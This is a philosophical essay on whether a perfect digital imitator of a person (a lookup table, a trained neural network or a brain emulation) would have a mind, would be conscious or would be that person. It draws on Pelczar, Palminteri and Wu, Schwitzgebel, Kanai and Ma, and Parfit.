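Existing digital twins get many answers wrong, so we can tell them from the people they imitate without a theory of mind. An imitator that always answered as the person would is harder to judge, because it raises three separate questions. Does it have a mind? Does it have this person's psychological patterns, such as her beliefs, memories and way of making decisions? Is it this person?

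An imitator can have a mind without being the person it imitates. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes an art project in which a group of Berlin artists obtained five years of a stranger's Google searches, reconstructed her life from them and filmed an actress re-enacting it. When the woman met the actress, she found the reconstruction often strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt. The actress had reproduced some of the woman's patterns from the outside, but she is not the woman.

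### Three imitators of one woman

Three hypothetical programs imitate the same woman in typed conversation. In any conversation up to an agreed length, each program gives every possible reply with the same probability as she would. The interface doesn't show how long a reply takes, so a slow program can still meet this standard.

- The lookup table stores her replies to every possible history of messages.
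- The trained model is a neural network with no more connections than her brain and no more updates per second. Its training rewarded only the right replies.
- The emulation has a simulated counterpart for every neuron and connection in her brain, copied from a scan, and a simulated body that does the typing.

Nobody can build any of these imitators today. Because they match through text, any difference in how we judge them must come from what is inside them, how they came about or what they would do through another interface.

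### When input and output are enough

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar (2026) takes the most permissive of the recent positions. He argues that any system with the same input-output properties as a person's brain has the same mind, whatever happens between input and output. He draws the interface at the brain's boundary, which consists of the sensory neurons that receive signals from the body and the motor neurons that send signals back. The relevant properties are the activity of these neurons and how the motor neurons would respond to any earlier sensory signals. On his view, a completely paralysed woman can still have beliefs, because her brain keeps these properties even when her muscles don't respond.

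In Pelczar's version of Block's machine, a computer running a vast Excel workbook replaces a person's brain. Each sheet lists every possible pattern of signals from the senses and, for each pattern, the signals to send to the muscles and the sheet to open next. Pelczar concludes that the resulting being would have a mind indistinguishable from the original person's.

He has two main arguments about beliefs, desires and intelligence. The first rests on the premises that beliefs and desires are the direct causes of the behaviour we associate with them, and that the brain's input-output properties are the direct causes of this behaviour. The second premise, which he calls uncontroversial, is open to doubt. A motor neuron fires because of activity in the neurons that feed it, which are part of the brain's internal wiring. This wiring explains why the motor neuron would fire after a certain sensory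 signal.

The second argument is that natural selection favoured brains mainly for their ability to think, and also mainly for making bodies behave usefully. Thinking must therefore consist of the properties that make bodies behave usefully, which are input-output properties. Pelczar admits that this doesn't settle the matter, since thinking might be the particular way brains control behaviour. So he examines the internal features that other philosophers consider necessary for thinking and argues that none of them is necessary.

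One such feature is efficiency. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals both regulate their temperature, though warm-blooded ones use more energy to do it. We can also imagine brains far more efficient than ours, and their existence wouldn't show that we don't think. If he is right, a computing budget limits which minds anyone could build, but doesn't affect whether a given system has a mind.

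David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that the table is static, because somebody wrote down all its responses in advance. Pelczar asks us to imagine a demon who, before Pelczar was born, wrote down everything his brain could do, and who now moves his brain from each state to the next by consulting the notes. Pelczar would still have a mind. This is a good reply to their objection, but it doesn't show that a mind can do without the brain's usual internal states, because the demon still puts the brain through all of them and the table has no such states.

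Pelczar adapts his argument about conscious experience from one by the philosopher David Chalmers. In it, surgeons replace a man's visual cortex with a workbook that sends the same signals to the rest of his brain, and install a switch that swaps the workbook for a real visual cortex. If the two produced different experiences, each flip of the switch would change the colours he experiences or make his visual experience vanish or return, while he went on believing that nothing had happened. Pelczar thinks no sane, sober person could be so badly mistaken.

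The argument is fairly persuasive when the table replaces one region, because the rest of the man's brain works as before and can still form beliefs about what he sees. It is weaker when the table replaces the whole brain, because no ordinary brain remains to hold those beliefs. Pelczar can extend it that far only by relying on his claim that beliefs are input-output properties, so the extended argument is no stronger than his case for that claim.

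Pelczar also considers a direct challenge to that claim. Suppose one part of a woman's brain is in one state when she believes the oven is on and in another when she believes it is off. A surgeon switches the state and at the same time rewires the part's connections so that nothing else in her brain changes. Pelczar says her belief stays the same. He compares the part to a rod that normally spins a magnet but no longer matters once it has come loose. This seems right, because a state that affects nothing probably isn't a belief. But in an ordinary brain the part does affect other parts, so the example gives little support to the claim that internal wiring never matters.

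On Pelczar's view, an imitator might contain a second mind. He imagines a person's brain connected to a body like the actor Jackie Chan's through two devices, which convert the signals so that the whole system has the input-output properties of Chan's brain. He concludes that one thinker is inside another and that the inner one is wrong about which body it has. A trained model that imitated the woman could likewise have both its own mind and hers.

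However, our three imitators match the woman's typed messages, but Pelczar's theory is about nerve signals. Her brain also disposes her to catch a ball or flinch at a noise. Pelczar says systems with similar input-output properties have correspondingly similar minds, but he doesn't say how to measure this similarity. The emulation has all her sensory and motor neurons, so on his view it has her mind. The table and the trained model match her only in part. On his view, they would have her mind too if we extended them to respond to every pattern of nerve signals as her brain would. Pelczar warns that failing to consider whether the usual requirements are too strict could have "serious consequences for both us and our creations".

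### Consciousness as an explanation of behaviour

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, also start from behaviour, but they treat it as evidence. They would attribute consciousness to a system when doing so helps explain and predict what it does. They argue that we already do this with other people, whose consciousness we cannot observe. Showing that a machine performs the same computations as a conscious brain could also be enough, but they don't require it. Researchers disagree about which computations matter and cannot read them directly from a brain or a large language model.

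They express the inference with Bayes' rule. If *C* means that the system is conscious and *B* is the behaviour we observe, then

P(*C* | *B*) = P(*B* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*B*).

The result depends on P(*C*), how likely we thought it was that the system is conscious before seeing its behaviour, and on P(*B*), how common the behaviour is across conscious and non-conscious systems. Palminteri and Wu put P(*C*) at practically 1 for other people. They put it much lower for language models, which are physically very unlike us and belong to a class with no known conscious members.

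Some invented numbers show how much P(*B*) matters. Suppose we start with a 1% chance that a program is conscious, and that a conscious program would converse fluently 90% of the time. If only one unconscious program in a thousand could converse fluently, fluent conversation would raise the chance of consciousness to about 90%. If training on human text let half of all unconscious programs do so, the chance would rise only to about 2%.

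Palminteri and Wu think current language models are very likely not conscious, partly because these models start afresh with each conversation, play any character on command, don't combine several senses and have no body. The first two reasons wouldn't apply to the trained model in our example, at least within the agreed length, because it would remember what the woman would remember and remain the same character. It would still have no senses or body. Palminteri and Wu also want tests designed to detect particular mental processes, since a model trained to sound conscious may pass ordinary tests.

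They reply to Block that no physical machine could hold his table, and that searching it would take forever. A scientist who gets prompt, sensible replies to almost any question may therefore infer intelligence, subject to what else is known about the system. The claim about searching is exaggerated, since Block's tree needs few steps per reply, although a signal would take billions of years to reach most entries in a table that large. The claim about size is correct. If we know a program is small enough to exist, we can reject the table as an explanation of its behaviour, though other explanations that don't involve consciousness may remain.

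If we knew that we were talking to the table, its stored replies would explain everything it did. Palminteri and Wu don't discuss this case, but their principle would then give us no reason to call the table conscious. They could still argue that the emulation is conscious, based on the evidence that it performs the same computations as the woman's brain.

Their principle is less useful for deciding whether an imitator has the woman's own patterns. They treat hypotheses about mental processes as good explanations of behaviour, whether or not the system literally carries out those processes. The same explanation could predict the behaviour of both the woman and the trained model even if they work differently, just as "it sorts the numbers" predicts the output of both merge sort and heapsort.

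Palminteri and Wu also doubt that consciousness is the right test of moral status. Many ethical theories base moral status on whether a being can feel pleasure and pain or has strong preferences, and most theories of consciousness don't cover these. Palminteri and Wu recommend caution as developers combine language models with goal-directed learning methods.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) extends the argument from behaviour, arguing that if an imitator matches a person on every empirical measure, we cannot consistently use that evidence to call one conscious and the other not. It concedes that other explanations, such as an unconscious simulation, may be just as simple for somebody who thinks consciousness requires biology. The condition is also very strict, because empirical measures include measurements of a system's internal activity. The table and the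 trained model would fail it as soon as somebody looked inside them.

### Behaviour that comes from mimicry

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that if we met aliens that behaved in sophisticated ways, we should presume they were conscious. Otherwise, humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious when others that behaved similarly were not. But Schwitzgebel and Pober think this presumption does not apply to a system designed to copy the superficial signs of consciousness.

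The idea of mimicry comes from evolutionary biology. In Schwitzgebel's *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), a mimic has a superficial feature that evolved or was designed to resemble a superficial feature of something else. Something that looks like a rattlesnake usually is one, but it could be a harmless snake that evolved the same appearance, or a rubber toy. Once we know there are many mimics around, looking like a rattlesnake is no longer good evidence of being one. Similarly, people who say "hello" are normally conscious, but a toy that says "hello" gives us no reason to think the toy is conscious. Schwitzgebel's post *New in Draft* applies the argument to current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

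This is an argument about evidence, so it doesn't show that a mimic lacks consciousness. In the talk *Against Organic/Artificial Parity in Consciousness Attributions* (2024), Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that an artificial being is conscious if it has whatever consciousness depends on. They think only that, other things being equal, we have less reason to believe that an artificial being is conscious than that an alien organism is.

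The same reasoning extends to a person's own patterns. When the woman writes that she misses Lisbon, the natural explanation is that she does, but when the trained model writes it, another explanation is that training rewarded the replies she would give. The table's replies also have an alternative explanation of this kind. But the emulation's builders copied her neurons, and its message results from how the copies interact. We can therefore treat its messages much as we treat hers, unless the builders adjusted it until it sounded right.

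A defender of the trained model could reply that complete equivalence is more than a superficial resemblance. A rubber snake only has to fool people at a glance, but a copy that had to strike, digest a mouse and look right when dissected would have to be very like a rattlesnake. Holding any kind of conversation on any subject is a much harder test than saying "hello". The theorem on minimal machines suggests how much of the person's past a perfect match would have to preserve.

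A brain-sized computing budget strengthens this reply, because the model can't store all its answers and has to calculate many of them. But it could calculate them differently from the woman, just as the two networks drew the same skull in different ways. The model's behaviour and budget together are evidence that it shares some structure with her, but they don't show that it shares the structure on which consciousness depends.

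### The same responses inside and out

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations between a program and a brain. A program simulates a brain if an observer can interpret its variables as the brain's. It implements the brain's computation if its states also change as the brain's would under all relevant inputs and perturbations. It realises the computation if those states are real distinctions in the program's own physical workings, and it duplicates the brain if it also has the same physical make-up. Kanai and Ma argue that realisation is the relation that matters if consciousness depends on computation.

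To test for it, we need a matching *h* that pairs each state of the woman's brain with one state of the program. It must also pair the inputs, the internal perturbations and the measurements that we can make. Let *F* give the state a system reaches from state *s* after perturbation *a* and input *w*. The matching must satisfy

*h*(*F*<sub>brain</sub>(*s*, *a*, *w*)) = *F*<sub>program</sub>(*h*(*s*), *h*(*a*), *h*(*w*)).

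For example, suppose we silence one of the woman's neurons, ask her where she used to live, and then find the program state that matches her brain's new state. We must reach the same program state if we instead start with the one that matched her brain before we silenced the neuron, silence the neuron's counterpart, and ask the program the same question. All the permitted measurements along the way must match too.

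The program must be running, so a brain scan stored on a disk doesn't qualify. It must include a body and surroundings if the relevant organisation extends to them. The parts responsible for its possible responses must also help produce its present state, so a designer can't meet the criterion by attaching idle machinery.

The table fails because it has no lasting part that corresponds to a neuron, and nearly all its entries are idle during any one conversation. The emulation passes if neurons and their connections are the right level of detail. The trained model passes only if training happened to produce parts that affect one another as the woman's neurons do, or as larger units of her brain do, and neither its replies nor its computing budget guarantees this.

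Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, a program that realises the organisation of a conscious brain has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions, and they don't claim to have shown that this condition holds. But according to Pelczar, Block now thinks we can attribute minds only to systems that process information with the brain's kind of electrical and chemical signals, so a digital emulation wouldn't qualify. Kanai and Ma answer that anyone who takes this view should say what the chemistry contributes, and that if this is essential, it belongs in the organisation that the program has to match.

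No real copy would match a brain exactly. Kanai and Ma therefore add an assumption, which is that a small difference in organisation makes only a small difference to the mind:

difference in mind ≤ *L* × difference in organisation,

where *L* is a fixed number. They don't estimate *L* or settle how to measure either difference, so we cannot yet say how accurate an emulation would have to be.

### Which perturbations count

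The verdicts also depend on which perturbations we include. All three imitators pass if we allow only typed messages, but perhaps only a biological duplicate passes if we allow every physical change. Warming the woman's brain by a few degrees would affect all her ion channels, as it does in the crab's stomach circuit, but warming the computer would not have the same effect on the emulation. Its builders could simulate temperature, but they would face the same problem with every drug and magnetic field.

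Kanai and Ma count only "admissible" perturbations, which belong to the system's own physical organisation. Ma and Kanai (2026) explain this in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* by separating three choices. The first is how to label the states. We could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a series of share prices, and nothing in the voltage favours either reading, but a voltage that opens a gate in a circuit does so whatever we call it. The second is which parts and perturbations to study. Scientists use a theory to choose them, but experiments can show that they chose badly if the predicted effects don't occur. The third is the scale of description, or grain, which Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics must determine.

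These conditions exclude arbitrary readings, but they can leave several reasonable ones. One condition is that when we group a system's states, the present group and the next input must determine the next group. The four-state parity machine meets this condition in three different ways:

| Grouping | What the two groups record |
|---|---|
| *a* with *b*, *c* with *d* | Whether the number of 1s is even or odd |
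| *a* with *c*, *b* with *d* | Whether the number of 0s is even or odd |
| *a* with *d*, *b* with *c* | Whether the total number of inputs is even or odd |

We could also leave all four states separate. The condition doesn't determine which description gives the machine's real organisation. Kanai and Ma call this the grain-selection problem and leave it open. Integrated information theory's rule is to take the scale at which integrated information is greatest, but Kanai and Ma don't adopt it.

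Whether the woman's imitators pass depends heavily on the choice of grain. If the right grain is the molecules inside each neuron, the emulation may fail, as Shiu's fly model did with the neuron type Usnea. If the right grain is much coarser, such as how her memories affect her moods and her moods affect her decisions, the trained model might pass, even if the same program would fail at a finer grain.

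### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows how each position applies to the three imitators when they match the woman through text alone. Some entries are inferences, because none of the philosophers and scientists discusses these exact cases.

| What the verdict depends on | Lookup table | Trained model | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output properties of the brain | Partial match | Partial match | Full match, so it has her mind |
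| Whether consciousness helps to explain the behaviour | No, because stored replies explain it | Uncertain without further tests | Probably conscious |
| Responses to internal perturbations | Fails | Fails unless training reproduced her organisation | Passes if neurons are the right grain |
| Whether the behaviour comes from mimicry | Her words are weak evidence of a mind | Her words are weak evidence of a mind | Her words are better evidence |

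A limit on size rules out the lookup table. This matters to anyone who infers a mind from behaviour, because it removes a rival explanation of that behaviour. It makes no difference to Pelczar, who thinks an enormous table could have a mind, or to Kanai and Ma, whose criterion the table fails at any size.

A limit on the number of steps could even favour the trained model over the emulation. A digital computer may need several steps to reproduce what one connection in the brain does in a single event. If we allowed only as many steps as there are such events in the woman's brain, the trained model could fit within the limit while the emulation did not. Raising the limit enough to allow the emulation would also allow many other programs.

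The most important discovery about the computing budget would be a proof that every program that matches the woman's behaviour within that budget shares her brain's organisation at the right grain. The trained model would then pass Kanai and Ma's test, and its replies would be good evidence of what was happening inside it. De Groote proved a similar result for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices, but nobody has come close to proving one for a person.

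### Whether the imitator would be her

Even an emulation with all the woman's patterns might be somebody else. Karpus and Strasser address this possibility using the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connectedness and continuity matter more in survival than identity does. Two people at different times are connected if, for example, the later one remembers the earlier one's actions or carries out her plans. They are continuous if overlapping chains of such connections link them.

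Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The copy has all the traveller's memories, beliefs and intentions, and Parfit considers this about as good as ordinary survival. If the machine made mistakes, a copy with a different favourite ice cream would still seem to be the traveller, but one with an entirely different personality would not. Parfit thinks it implausible that a single brain cell could make the difference between the traveller and someone else. He says that in some cases in between, the question of whether they are the same person has no answer.

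An emulation raises a further problem if the woman is still alive. Two emulations of her would be distinct from each other, so they could not both be identical to her. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival could still hold between her and each of them. Kanai and Ma say that two systems with the same organisation are two instances of the same process. They also say that their result doesn't show that personal identity survives copying.

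Philosophers disagree about whether the cause of psychological continuity matters. Parfit distinguished three versions of the view. On the narrow version, continuity must have its normal cause, which is the continued existence of the person's brain, so none of the three imitators could continue the woman's life. On the wide version, any reliable cause is enough, and an accurate brain scan could provide one. On the widest version, any cause is enough. Parfit preferred the widest version. He compared an unreliable cause to an unreliable medical treatment that happens to cure a patient, who is then just as well as if the treatment had been reliable.

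The cause matters mainly because a memory has to come from what it is a memory of. If a stranger by chance formed a vivid mental picture that matched an afternoon the woman spent in Lisbon, the stranger wouldn't be remembering that afternoon. So even on the widest version, we need some causal link between her life and the later state.

The trained model could have such a link, since it could learn from her letters that she lived in Lisbon. But a biographer could learn this the same way without remembering Lisbon, so the kind of state matters as well as its cause. To be completely equivalent, the model would also have to give the right answers about things she has never told anyone. Where her records contain no clue to an answer, the builders would need information from her brain or extraordinary luck. If they relied on luck, the model would not count as continuing her life under the wide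 version.

Two lookup tables could have the same contents but different origins. Strangers might have guessed every reply in the first, and a compiler like McDermott's might have calculated every reply in the second from the emulation. The second table would have a reliable causal link to her brain, but psychological continuity also requires psychological states at both ends of that link. If Pelczar is right, a table that covered all her nerve signals would have such states. If a mind requires the organisation that Kanai and Ma describe, the table would contain information about her memories but would not have any memories.

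Karpus and Strasser propose that continued existence comes in degrees, so a replica could extend someone's personhood without being identical to that person. One early replica was DigiDan, a version of the language model GPT-3 that researchers fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. Even experts struggled to distinguish its answers to philosophical questions from his, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. Dennett suggested that such replicas were counterfeits. The researchers deleted DigiDan after he died in 2024, as they had agreed with him.

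DigiDan could imitate Dennett's answers to some philosophical questions, which is very little of what Parfit's relation covers. A replica with more of a person's memories, intentions and character would more plausibly extend that person's life. Karpus and Strasser ask whether such a relation would give people special rights over the creation of their replicas and the personal data others could use to build them.
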